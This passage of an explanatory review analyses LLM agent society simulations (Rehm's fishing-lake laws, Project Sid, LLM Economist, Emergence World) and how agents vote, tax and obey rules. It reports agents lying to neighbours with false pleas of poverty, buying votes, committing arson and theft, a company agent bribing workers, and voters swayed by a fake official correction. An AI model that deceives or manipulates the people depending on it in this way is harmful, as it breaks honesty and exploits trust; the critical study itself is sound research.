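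The law applies when the stock falls to a set level. It limits every agent to the catch it needs to survive, then suspends any agent whose last catch and savings total less than seven units. In the immediate version, the trigger is just above the current stock, so the law would apply at once and the ballot lists an agent as removed. In the deferred version, the trigger is 10 units, which the stock has not yet reached, so the ballot lists no effects. Each of these two versions has a harmless counterpart that raises the same agent's catch limit instead of removing it. The fifth version is the deferred law plus a sentence naming the agent it would later remove.

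| When the law acts | Approval if it removes the agent | Approval if it helps the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, agent named | 8.3% | 60.1% |
| If the stock falls to 10, no agent named | 54.7% | 63.0% |
| If the stock falls to 10, future victim named | 32.6% | not tested |

Approval is about 52 percentage points lower for immediate laws that remove someone than for immediate laws that help someone, but the gap is about 8 points when the laws are deferred.

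Rehm's checks suggest that many voters noticed the deferred removal and approved it anyway. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal in explaining their vote, as did 80 per cent of those who saw the full source code. With Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B, every voter who mentioned it voted for the law. When voters saw the code instead of the summary, they approved the deferred removal 35.4 per cent of the time and the immediate one 4.2 per cent. Approval of the harmless laws also dropped sharply, so the code seems to have made voters more cautious in general.

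In a follow-up, Rehm separated the effects of timing and naming by having some ballots state only that one agent would be removed. Approval of an immediate removal was 15.0 per cent without a name and 9.3 per cent with one. Approval of a deferred removal was 55.0 per cent without a name and 33.0 per cent with one. Timing therefore mattered more than naming, which mostly affected the vote of the agent to be removed. Naming cut voters' support for their own deferred removal from 53.8 to 15.3 per cent, but for a peer's only from 56.1 to 50.6 per cent.

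Rehm is only partly right to present these as the same removal in different forms. The immediate law is certain to remove somebody, while the deferred law does so only if the stock falls to 10. In the live games, groups passed 66 deferred exile laws, and 42 of them led to no removal. A voter may therefore discount the harm because it is uncertain, not because of how the law is worded. It would be fairer to compare the laws after telling voters that the stock is certain to reach 10 in the next round. Even so, uncertainty about the crisis cannot explain why voters became much less willing to accept their own deferred removal once they saw their name.

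### Notes on duty, self-interest and due process

A second ballot experiment used a simpler law that permanently removes one agent, either the voter or a peer. Rehm added one of several notes at the start of the prompt and changed nothing else. The experiment covered all eight models and three levels of scarcity, with and without extended reasoning, for 5,760 ballots in all. The last column of the table covers a lake that can feed only four of the five agents.

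| Note | Approve removing a peer | Approve own removal | Approve own removal, failing lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| Communal duty | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Self-interest | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |

With no note, agents responded sensibly to scarcity, accepting their own removal 4 per cent of the time when the lake could feed everyone and 34 per cent when it could not. The note on duty raised the 34 per cent to 91, and the note on self-interest lowered it to 2.5. Rehm infers that these models have almost no stable disposition towards self-sacrifice.

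The duty note goes beyond suggesting an attitude, though, because it presents support for hard removals as a virtue and the group's survival as the reward for the sacrifice. Rehm therefore accepts that its effect is an upper limit on what framing can do. Similarly, the self-interest note includes an instruction to agents to put their own survival above any claim about the greater good, so agents that vote that way may only be following it.

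The due-process result is open to the same reading. This note reduced support for removing a peer by about 28 points, compared with 10 for the note that the peer would die. Rehm takes this to mean that procedure deters agents more than a peer's death does. But the due-process note permits removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The law on the ballot met none of these conditions, so voting for it meant breaking a stated rule, whereas no rule forbade removing an agent that would die. The models may respect explicit rules without caring more about procedure than about death.

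The results with extended reasoning fit that interpretation. On the failing lake, extended reasoning raised approval from 34 of 70 ballots to 53 without the due-process note, but lowered it from 30 to 18 with the note. Models that reasoned for longer seem to have followed both the survival arithmetic and the stated procedure more closely.

Under every note, voters reported an ethical concern in more than 90 per cent of ballots. This is weak evidence of moral reluctance, because the prompt defined a concern as any morally relevant cost, and almost every removal has one.

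Voters were also easy to mislead. Rehm searched for a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to remove an agent from a lake that could feed everyone. The most effective message was a fake official correction, which falsely said that the lake was failing, that the agent had agreed to leave and that it would receive support afterward. Approval rose from 3 to 37 of 40 ballots. One member who lied convincingly about the lake could therefore get a group of such agents to pass a harmful law, even if the others meant no harm.

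This evidence comes from a single author's study of one resource, with five agents per group and five runs per model in each condition. Each ballot experiment tested only one basic law. The agents could change only a fixed list of things by law, and they could not change the voting rule. A larger society, a secret ballot or a two-thirds majority might produce different results. Within these limits, the laws that pass meet the first three conditions for an institution more clearly than GovSim's spoken quotas did, at least on the abundant lake, where no Haiku 4.5 group reached round twelve without such laws. The fourth condition is hard to judge because the program enforces the laws.

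### Laws from a separate legislature

In *Law in Silico*, the agents who live under the laws neither write them nor vote on them. One experiment simulates an isolated town with one company and three workers. They act twice a month for four months. DeepSeek-Chat plays every part, including the legislator and the judge. The company wants to maximise its capital, and its prompt allows it to break the law if the likely gain outweighs the risk. The workers want good pay, short hours, savings and a safe workplace. They can negotiate, sue, strike or sabotage.

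The judge may punish only what an existing law forbids. If a worker sues over something that no law covers, the case goes to the legislator, which may write a new law. The workers can therefore influence the law by choosing what to sue over.

In the towns with no law, the workers' protests won small concessions at first. The company then began offering bonuses to individual workers to break up the protests. It did so eight times over six runs, and in seven of those cases fewer than two workers kept protesting. In the towns with a legislature, laws began to restrict the company's tactics in the second month, and the company switched to tactics that were still legal. Average worker welfare there was 67.5 on the study's index, compared with 58.8 in the lawless towns. But there were only six runs of each kind and the scores varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

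A small episode is better evidence of a working institution. Where the law set a minimum wage of 30 an hour, the company might pay 29.50 to test the workers' reaction, then return to 30 when they sued. It complied because it now expected someone to enforce the rule, which is the fourth condition. Enforcement also required a worker to use a turn to sue, whereas in Rehm's lake the program enforces every law automatically.

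*Law in Silico* tested the effect of making lawsuits more expensive by charging workers $200 and marking them absent from work whenever they sued. Average welfare fell from 74.7 to 69.6. The paper attributes the drop to workers being discouraged from suing, but its own counts don't support this, since workers sued 5.8 times per run with the fee and 5.5 times without it. They also protested less and worked more with the fee. The fee may instead have lowered welfare by reducing workers' savings, which are part of the welfare index.

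Corruption had a clearer effect on the courts. In the corrupt version, any ruling or law that favoured the workers had a 70 per cent chance of being reversed in the company's favour. Workers' lawsuits fell from 7 to 3.7 per run, while the company's rose from 0.8 to 4.3. The researchers built in the corruption, so this shows how agents respond to a biased court, not how a court becomes biased.

The framework also simulates large populations. The researchers gave 10,000 agents profiles based on national statistics and asked each to choose what to do in a tempting situation, such as seeing a luxury bag it could not afford. Fewer agents chose the crime as the stated punishment became harsher. In one country, none did once the prompt described serious consequences as likely, although real punishments never deter everyone. The researchers also compared these choices with official crime rates and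 reported broad agreement, but one model, Llama-3.3-70B, chose assault 12 per cent of the time in a country where the real rate is 0.26 per cent. Even a close match would mean little, because a country's crime rate does not measure how people act in one particular moment of temptation.

The 2026 version connects the two levels by applying laws that evolved in the small conflicts to large populations. This tests whether a law works beyond the dispute that produced it, which is not possible in Rehm's lake. It does not test whether the people bound by the law would have chosen it. In the town, a vote would be an easy way to find out, since the three workers could outvote the company.

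## Taxes and a constitution open to amendment: Project Sid

*Project Sid*, a technical report that the start-up Altera published in 2024, includes an experiment in which 25 agents in Minecraft paid a tax, listened to campaigners argue about it and then voted on whether to change it. The workers in *Law in Silico*, a later experiment, could not vote on the laws that governed them.

Altera's *What is Project Sid?* says the company wanted to build "digital humans" and considered relationships between people a critical part of being human. The agents ran mostly on GPT-4o, and the project is now part of the field's early history. Altera has since become Fundamental Research Labs. According to Data Phoenix's *Fundamental Research Labs secures $33M to build next gen AI agents*, the company has moved on to products such as a spreadsheet agent.

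Each agent in *Project Sid* has about ten modules that run at the same time, including memory, goals, social awareness, speech and physical skills. Because separate modules control speech and action, an agent might promise a neighbour a pickaxe and then go exploring instead. To prevent this, a central module makes the main decisions and passes them to the others.

In one of the other experiments, 30 agents with the same personality and the same shared goal took up different jobs, such as farming, mining and guarding, and mostly kept them. Agents without the social modules, which let them keep track of one another's goals, did not settle into jobs this way. In a single run with 500 agents, 20 priests spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion about a Flying Spaghetti Monster, because their prompts told them to. The researchers counted any agent that said "Pasta" or "Spaghetti" as at least an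 indirect convert, so the count may include agents that were only talking about food.

### Twenty minutes of tax politics

The tax experiment has 29 agents. Twenty-five are ordinary villagers who pay tax and vote, three are influencers who campaign for or against taxation, and one is an election manager who stays in a remote location. The researchers wrote the first constitution, which requires each villager to put 20 per cent of its inventory into a community chest in every tax season. A season occurs every 120 seconds and lasts 20 seconds, and the villagers receive a signal when payment is due.

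| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–600 | Five tax seasons under the 20 per cent law |
| 300 | Villagers and influencers comment on the constitution |
| 360 | The election manager turns the comments into amendments |
| 420 | Villagers vote on each amendment |
| 480 | The manager has counted the votes and applied the result |
| 600 | Every agent receives the new constitution |
| 600–1,200 | Five more tax seasons |

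The tax applies to everything a villager owns, including what it has already paid tax on. At a rate of 20 per cent, a villager who gathered nothing new would lose about two-thirds of its possessions over five seasons, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. At 9 per cent, it would lose a little over a third.

The election manager, itself a language-model agent, reads everyone's comments and drafts a few amendments meant to reflect all the opinions in them. The villagers vote yes, no or abstain on each one, and another call to the model rewrites the constitution to include those that passed. The final rule therefore combines supplied text with changes that an agent drafted and the villagers approved.

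All three influencers in a run are on the same side. The prompt for Thorin, an anti-tax influencer, describes a warrior and community leader who thinks 20 per cent is far too high and wants a rate of "around 5-10%". Lira, a pro-tax influencer, is a miner who wants a rate of at least 25 per cent. TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* reported that pro- and anti-tax factions "began debating and arguing ahead of the votes", but the researchers had written those positions into the prompts.

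### What the villagers paid

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, agents had all their modules and could amend the constitution. In the second, they could comment, but the constitution was frozen. In the third, they could amend it but lacked the social, goal and grounding modules. Grounding modules help an agent keep track of what is really happening. Each condition had four runs with anti-tax influencers and four with pro-tax influencers, for 24 runs in all.

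| Condition | Payments after 600 seconds, anti-tax influencers | Payments after 600 seconds, pro-tax influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Full agents, amendable constitution | Fell | Rose |
| Full agents, frozen constitution | No change | No change |
| Reduced agents, amendable constitution | Rose | Rose |

Before any amendment, the villagers with all their modules paid roughly 20 per cent, as the law required. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the new constitution lowered the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and the average payment fell to 9 per cent.

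*Project Sid* concludes from the third condition that influence cannot spread properly among the villagers without the missing modules. The result does not support so strong a conclusion, because the reduced agents lost several modules at once and paid more tax even when every influencer was campaigning for lower taxes. They may have voted for higher rates, or they may no longer have paid what the law required. Comparing their payments with the text of each amended constitution would show which explanation is correct.

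### Did they follow the law, and did they change it?

The report claims that its agents both follow collective rules and change them. The frozen condition is good evidence that they follow the rules. The influencers campaigned there too, but the constitution was not amended and payments held steady. Payments would have changed if the influencers could talk villagers into paying less without an amendment, or if villagers tended to pay more or less as a run went on. The change in the constitution's text is therefore the likely cause of the change in payments where amendments were allowed. This meets the third condition for an institution, that the rule alter behaviour, more clearly than GovSim's spoken quotas did.

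It is a separate question whether the villagers paid because of what they expected from others. The researchers left out police because enforcement agents would have been complicated to build, so a villager who kept everything faced no official penalty. In several runs, one villager with the job of guard chose to watch over the chests, which protected the taxes already paid but didn't make anyone pay. Without a penalty, the villagers may have been treating the constitution as one more instruction in the prompt. GovSim agents responded similarly to a sentence that stated the sustainable catch.

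To test why the villagers pay, researchers could tell them that most of their neighbours had stopped paying. If they still paid 20 per cent, they would be obeying the text and not relying on one another. Researchers could also show them the same constitution labelled as a rejected draft. Villagers who still paid the rate in it would be following a number whether or not it was law.

The second half of the claim is weaker. The tax rate in the anti-tax run, 5 to 10 per cent, is the same as the one in Thorin's prompt. The villagers voted on amendments, which needed their support to pass, but this rate could have reached the ballot without persuading any of them, because the influencers also submitted comments and the election manager had instructions to reflect every opinion. All 24 runs included influencers, and in each run they all took the same side, so the experiment can't show whether villagers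 would have changed the tax unprompted, or how they would have voted after hearing both sides.

It is also unclear whether the vote itself affected compliance. The researchers could have tested this by imposing the same amendment without an election. If payments had still fallen to 9 per cent, the villagers would have been responding to the new text rather than to their own part in adopting it.

The researchers are fairly open about how far this is from self-government. They say real progress would require agents to develop their own rules and turn them into laws, and they supplied a legal system as a first step. They also accept that models trained on human knowledge cannot show how democracy or money might arise from nothing. The villagers had one chance in twenty minutes to amend the constitution, whereas in a later simulation, Emergence World, a constitution could grow over about two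 weeks.

### Who sets the tax in later simulations

In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a single agent called the planner sets tax rates. In *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026), the researchers script the institutions and the members of a society choose which one to join. The taxed agents don't draft the rule in either study. Rehm's agents, by contrast, could write laws that moved fish through a common treasury.

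| Simulation | Who writes the tax rule | What taxed agents decide | How the tax is collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Project Sid* | Researchers first, then a manager agent drafting from comments | Whether to approve amendments, and how much to pay | Villagers deposit it, with no penalty for evasion |
| Karten and colleagues, standard version | A planner agent, within supplied brackets | How many hours to work | The program deducts it |
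| Karten and colleagues, election version | An elected planner, within supplied brackets | Who becomes planner, and how many hours to work | The program deducts it |
| Richards and colleagues | Researchers, or a search program pursuing a goal they set | Which institution to join, if any | Members pay, and the institution can punish them |

In *LLM Economist*, 100 workers run on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each has a fixed skill level, drawn from a distribution based on US census data, and a persona, such as a nurse or a start-up founder, with opinions about tax. With s for skill, l for hours worked, T(z) for the tax on an income of z and R for a rebate:

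z = s × l

income after tax = z − T(z) + R

The program divides all the revenue equally, so R is the same for everyone. If one worker earns 20 and another earns 80, a flat tax of 25 per cent raises 25 in total. Each gets 12.5 back, leaving them with 27.5 and 72.5.

At the start of each tax year, the planner can move the rate in each of the seven US federal brackets by up to 20 percentage points. It tries to maximise social welfare, which Karten and colleagues define as the sum of workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income, so a gain to a poor worker counts for more. The planner's prompt includes the best schedule so far and the welfare it produced.

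They compare the planner's rates with the actual US rates and with a benchmark from the economist Emmanuel Saez, whose formula for the best marginal rate at a given income is:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the value society places on extra money for people above that income, relative to the average person. The number a describes how incomes are spread around that level, and e is how strongly people's earnings fall when taxes rise. With G at 0.25, a at 2 and e at 0.5, the best rate is 43 per cent. If e doubles to 1, the best rate falls to 27 per cent.

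According to the paper's abstract, the planner improved on Saez's solutions, but in the paper's results the Saez-style schedule did better. With seven brackets, it raised welfare by 114 per cent over the US rates, compared with 93 per cent for the planner's schedule. This is weaker evidence against the planner than it might seem, because the researchers found the Saez-style schedule by changing the planner's own schedule and keeping the best result, and a search like that is almost certain to match or beat its starting point.

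I would be more cautious about the 93 per cent.

In this version, a worker unhappy with its taxes loses utility, and the researchers set the penalty so that a rate one bracket out of line would halve the worker's utility. Removing that penalty doubles utility even if income stays the same. Much of the gain may therefore come from the personas approving of their tax rates rather than from earning or keeping more.

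In the election version, workers elect a planner each year after reading the candidates' platforms. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted depending on who had won. The program holds the annual election and applies majority rule, although Karten and colleagues say these patterns appeared without hard-coded voting rules. The workers supplied the alliances and the platforms. The evidence comes from one run of each size.

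Workers in *LLM Economist* have nothing to spend their rebates on, so the model leaves out how redistribution affects the wider economy. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) built a town with shops, wages and prices in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, and gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees from a government account to 20 of its 100 agents, chosen at random. Almost two simulated weeks later, those agents still held 96.7 per cent of the money. People typically spend between 20 and 50 per cent of a windfall. A tax that moved money to agents like these would do little to increase spending in the shops.

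Richards and colleagues avoided language models because they considered them poor at this kind of numerical reasoning. The 20 members of their society instead follow an algorithm fitted to how people play a trading game. In each round, a player decides how many tokens to keep, how many to give to others and how many to use on attacking others to steal their wealth. An institution is an additional player that follows a script for collecting fees, punishing offenders and sharing out what is left.

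In one set of experiments, a search program chose the settings for a single government. When the members started out equal, the governments that served them best held no more than 3 per cent of society's wealth. When four of the 20 members were thieves, that share rose to between 27 and 30.5 per cent, because the government needed wealth to fight them.

In another set of simulations, members of an unequal society could join one of two institutions or neither. About 70 per cent of the poorest members chose the one designed to reduce inequality, while 56 per cent of the richest chose the one that paid members back in proportion to their fees. The first attracted slightly more members, 39 per cent against 34 or 35, but held 3.8 per cent of society's wealth, compared with 13.9 per cent for the second. A rich supporter therefore strengthened an institution far more than a poor supporter did, unlike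 in *Project Sid*, where every villager had one vote.

The most popular institution in the study attacked anyone who didn't belong to it. It attracted 87 per cent of members, compared with 8 per cent for an otherwise identical institution that left outsiders alone. Once nearly everyone had joined, there were few outsiders to rob, and the society grew richer than it would have with no institutions. The institution's support is a poor measure of approval, because the members' training favoured whatever strategy made them richest and staying outside was dangerous. But the result does show that enforcement can give agents a reason to pay, which the villagers in Minecraft never had.

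## Fifteen days of self-government: Emergence World

In Emergence World, a simulation run by the company Emergence AI, ten agents could amend their constitution as often as they liked for fifteen days of real time, whereas the villagers in *Project Sid* had one chance to vote on theirs. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the same town and changed only the language models behind its residents. One town added 32 articles to its constitution and recorded no crimes, while two others added none and died out within a week.

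### How a town works

The town has more than 40 locations, and the agents have over 120 tools, ranging from sending a message to setting a building on fire. Many tools work only in one place, so an agent has to go to the town hall to propose or vote on a law. The agents also receive New York's weather and live news, and can search the internet.

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits. To earn more, agents present their recent achievements to one another every few days and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them.

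The researchers supplied a constitution of five articles:

1. Agents may amend the constitution if 70 per cent of them vote in favour.
2. Every agent must take part in votes and use independent judgement.
3. Stagnation breaches the social contract, and no claim of progress counts without a verifiable product or a repeatable demonstration.
4. Agents may rename or redefine themselves but remain responsible for what they did before.
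5. Agents earn credits by contributing to the city, and requests for grants must include evidence.

With ten agents alive, a proposal needs seven supporters, including the proposer. An administrator, a separate language model with no character in the town, then carries out the decision. It can amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or delete an agent. A vote can also redistribute credits.

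The administrator therefore carries out only some of the town's laws. If the agents vote to delete a member, the administrator does it, much as the program enforced laws at Rehm's lake. An article about how residents should behave only adds text to the constitution. The agents can file complaints at a police station and vote to sanction an offender, but no official makes anyone obey.

### What became of the five towns

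The crime totals come from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The other results come from Akkil and colleagues' paper. A crime is a punch, theft or arson that succeeded.

| Town | Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | Share of votes in favour | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 12 |
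| Mixed | All four models | 3 | 352 | Near 55% | 15 |
| Grok | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | High | 0 |
| GPT | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes | 0 |

In the Grok town, fighting began within hours. A resident called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who hit back at once, and a little over an hour later a third, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Everyone was dead after about four days. The GPT residents committed almost no crimes but failed to keep themselves alive, and all ten died within seven days. They made proposals but never voted on them, although Article 2 makes silence a violation of civic duty. Neither town added an article, contrary to Riethmüller's report in *Research simulation* that the GPT town enacted two laws and the Grok town legislated diligently.

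The towns differed only in their models, so the models must account for most of these differences. But the prompts encouraged both law-making and violence. Each agent has a need called influence, which it can restore by getting a proposal accepted, writing a good blog post, or punching or intimidating someone, though the prompt describes physical violence as criminal. Anchor's role description lists "physical confrontations" as a way to create conflict, and Blackbox's includes the advice to take what it can. Claude's agents mostly restored their influence legally, while Grok's agents fought.

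### The laws of the Claude town

The Claude residents ratified twelve measures on their first day. Akkil and colleagues give the titles or subjects of several of the town's laws, but not their wording. The text the researchers supplied already contained the ideas behind three of the four laws in the table.

| Measure | Proposed by | Similar text in the prompts or constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction tax, redistributing credits from stagnant agents | Flora | Flora's role is to push for taxes and redistribution, and to make doing nothing expensive |
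| Falsifiability standard, requiring public research claims to be testable | Anchor | Article 3 rejects claims without a product or a repeatable demonstration |
| Wager accountability | Not stated | Kade's role is to bet publicly on predictions and report every result |
| Reputation protocol, with earned trust scores | Anvil | None as close |

The researchers describe these proposals as spontaneous. The agents chose when to make them and how to word them, but an agent that proposes a tax after being told to propose taxes did not come up with the idea itself. In the Grok town, Flora had the same role description and warned Anchor about an hour into the run that "tax evaders pay first", although that town never added a tax to its constitution. The idea of a tax evidently came with the character, whichever model played it.

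The titles omit most of the information needed to judge whether agents complied. The inaction tax took credits from inactive agents, but its title includes neither a rate nor a definition of inactivity. The wager rule presumably made agents accountable for their bets. Akkil and colleagues note that their count of new articles doesn't measure compliance.

They do record that the inaction tax was "implemented", but this is weak evidence that anyone paid it. In the mixed town, the town hall also marked a proposal to create a new resident called Lux v1.07 as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux. They passed a welcome protocol, and the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, published a welcome letter. The later audit of the agents' honesty counts a statement about Lux as misinformation, although an agent that had read the town hall's records could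 have believed it.

The distribution of credits does not settle the question either. The Claude town finished with a Gini coefficient of 0.48, on a scale from 0 (all agents hold the same amount) to 1 (one agent holds everything). It was the most equal of the three surviving towns, but there was no Claude town without the tax to compare it with. A better check would be to look in the ledger, which records every transfer of credits, for whether inactive agents lost any after the tax passed. The paper says logs will be available for each run, but in June 2026 the project's code repository, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, still listed the full record of the agents' actions as coming soon.

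Some residents of the Claude town ran two planned experiments in which they published claims they knew to be false, to see how the others would react. In one, Anvil told another agent, Spark, to post the false claim on a blog or the public billboard. According to Akkil and colleagues, the town's falsifiability articles rewarded this kind of test. If so, a law about the quality of evidence led agents to spread falsehoods, though it may not have been the only cause, because two of the role descriptions already called for social experiments.

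### Ninety-eight per cent in favour

Akkil and colleagues classify the Claude town as "stable deliberative governance". A town meets their criteria if its agents use the town hall throughout the run, its population remains intact, violations stay near zero, and it adds to its rules or shared state. The criteria don't require agents to disagree about anything or to obey the laws they pass.

The town's residents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 per cent were in favour. That is about 325 votes for and seven against, although Fortune (2026) reported all 332 as votes in favour. The researchers treat 55 to 85 per cent approval as healthy and anything higher as rubber-stamping, so by their own measure the town barely deliberated. The constitution makes voting compulsory and restores an author's influence when a proposal passes, which weakens the researchers' argument that so many votes suggest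 active engagement. The residents also largely ignored a warning in the prompt not to vote for everything.

The voting rule may leave some dissent unrecorded. A proposal passes automatically once it has six votes besides the proposer's, so the remaining three agents may never vote. But if three agents had opposed each proposal and the agents had voted in random order, there would have been about 150 votes against instead of seven. Either opposition must have been rare, or opponents tended not to vote.

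A likely explanation for the Claude town's high approval rate is that its ten agents were copies of one model, which may agree before any of them has argued for anything. Approval fell to near 55 per cent in the mixed town, where the same ten characters began with the same constitution but ran on different models. Sharing a model does not guarantee agreement, though, because the Gemini town also ran on one model and its approval rate was in the healthy range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be more inclined than Gemini 3 Flash to approve what others suggest. To test whether the agents agree with proposals or are only being polite, the researchers could submit a few that plainly harm the town and see whether they pass.

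The Claude town had the highest participation according to Emergence AI's post, which press reports follow, but in the paper the mixed town had the highest. The two accounts also differ on the Grok town's approval, which is in the healthy range in the post and high in the paper.

### False pleas of poverty

The crime count leaves out lying. To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 actions from the five towns. They then used the ledger, the votes and other records to check each statement it flagged as deceptive.

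| Town | Statements flagged | Confirmed lies | False pleas of poverty among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 18 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a typical case, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, but the ledger showed that it still had some. The researchers left out the other eleven flagged statements in the Claude town because they were part of the planned experiments, which the agents had declared.

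The figure of 18 makes the Claude town look worse than it was in some respects. The same plea sent to five neighbours counts five times, and all 29 flagged statements come from about six episodes. The Grok residents told four such lies before dying out in about four days, a daily rate similar to Claude's. The Gemini town lasted as long as Claude's and had only three, although the classifier came from the same family of models and may have missed some.

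Even so, the lies matter for judging the town's government. Agents need credits to survive, so a false plea for credits exploits neighbours' willingness to keep each other alive. The town had passed a system of trust scores, but Akkil and colleagues do not report whether lying lowered any agent's score. The classifier flagged no deception in the Claude town until the tenth day, so a one-week study would have found none. This supports the researchers' argument for long runs.

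Spider's Web's *Zrobili miasteczko dla botów. Jeden zapomniał, żeby przeżyć* (2026) reported that the Claude town never broke the law. Whether that is true depends on whether deception was illegal, and the Emergence World paper is inconsistent on this. Its description of the experiment lists deception among the explicit prohibitions, but the published prompts and constitution ban only violence, theft and arson.

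Agents also tried to buy votes, mostly without success. The Grok residents made about 25 offers, but the researchers could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns. In one, two Grok agents traded votes without exchanging credits. In the other, an agent in the mixed town accepted payment for its vote, then returned the credits and announced that it was not for sale.

### Claude, Grok and Gemini in mixed company

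The mixed town had three agents running Gemini, three running Grok, two running GPT-5-mini and two running Claude. The table shows violations as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | Characters in the mixed town | Town of its own | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Anchor, Flora, Mira | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Genome, Anvil, Blackbox | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon, Spark | 0.4% | 0.5% |
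| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kade, Lovely | 0.0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call the change "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms its neighbours follow. Most attention has gone to the Claude agents. Emergence AI presents them as evidence that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, and Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) reported that they learned to steal and intimidate in order to survive.

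The evidence for this is three acts by one agent. On day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade did nothing of the kind to anyone else, and Lovely committed no violations. Together the two took 8,168 actions. Kade's conduct looks more like retaliation than a norm picked up from the neighbours. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so we can't tell how it would have reacted there. One could even see the thefts as private punishment of an arsonist whom the town had failed to stop. Placing Claude agents among violent neighbours who never attack them would better test whether the agents imitate what they see.

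The numbers are also too small to show much. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town without a violation, but even at its violation rate in the mixed town, it would have had roughly a one in four chance of doing so.

The Grok agents changed far more, and for the better. The researchers credit a law-abiding majority with restraining them, but elsewhere describe the Claude pair as living among a "high-violation majority". The figures by agent support the first description, since two of the ten agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations.

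But the two Grok figures cover different characters. Grok played all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one. Anchor and Flora, who took part in the first day's violence in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. A fairer comparison would include only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in both towns. Akkil and colleagues do compare one character, Kade, across models. Its violation rate was 3.6 per cent when it ran on Grok and 0.07 per cent when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. This shows that the model matters a great deal, but not that living alongside other models changed how Grok behaved.

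The mixed town's institutions did little to protect it. Its residents voted more than those of any other town and added 15 articles, while Flora's arson rose from three buildings on day 4 to twelve on day 12. Crime eventually levelled off. The researchers suggest this may be a sign of restraint, but the company's post gives a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten residents had died. The post also reports 352 crimes in the town, while the paper's breakdown by agent gives 237.

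One of the mixed town's votes had a clear effect, because it removed Mira, one of the town's two main offenders, who had committed 102 of the 237 violations. After the town's government and Mira's relationships broke down, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as the only act left that "preserves coherence". Rehm's agents also sometimes voted for their own removal, and their answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A Romanian news report, *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, mistakenly places this episode in the Gemini town, where all ten agents survived, and credits the Claude agents with writing the constitution, which the researchers had supplied.

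### One published run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern each time, but they published detailed results for only one run per town. This evidence is probably enough to trust that the Grok town tends to collapse and the Claude town to survive, but not to trust finer differences, such as 15 new articles in the mixed town against 12 in the Gemini town, because nobody outside the company knows how much these figures vary between runs. All five towns also had the same ten characters, including a tax reformer, a gambler and a professional troublemaker, so the results may depend on that cast.

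The researchers chose cheaper models to limit the cost of running ten agents for fifteen days, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking of the companies' best systems. The comparison may favour Claude, since Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized model and GPT-5-mini is one of OpenAI's small ones. The Grok agents ran on a version without extended reasoning, and in Rehm's experiments extended reasoning made a large difference to whether groups survived.

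Emergence AI built the platform, chose the measures and assigned the labels, and some of the labels fit poorly. It classifies the GPT town as "dysfunction without governance", a category it defines as having an intact population, although all ten of the town's residents died. The company also concludes that training alone cannot reliably constrain such agents and that formally verified safeguards are needed, but the study did not test such safeguards against any alternative.

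All five towns ran in parallel, although Riethmüller's press account described the mixed town as a later attempt made because the others had failed. Emergence AI has announced a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT-5.4, which would show whether the outcomes hold for stronger models. No results appear to be public as of early October 2026. To learn whether the laws matter, the company would also need to run the same town with the town hall closed.

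## Institutions that exist only in text: Concordia and Moltbook

In Emergence World, ordinary code kept the ledger and a separate model carried out some of the town's votes. Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for building simulated societies, can leave far more to a model. Each agent states in words what it is trying to do, and another language model, the game master, writes down what happens. Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has no game master, but its agents can do little besides post, comment and vote on posts. In both, agents can easily declare an institution, but it is hard to tell whether the declaration has changed anything.

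### A court in Concordia

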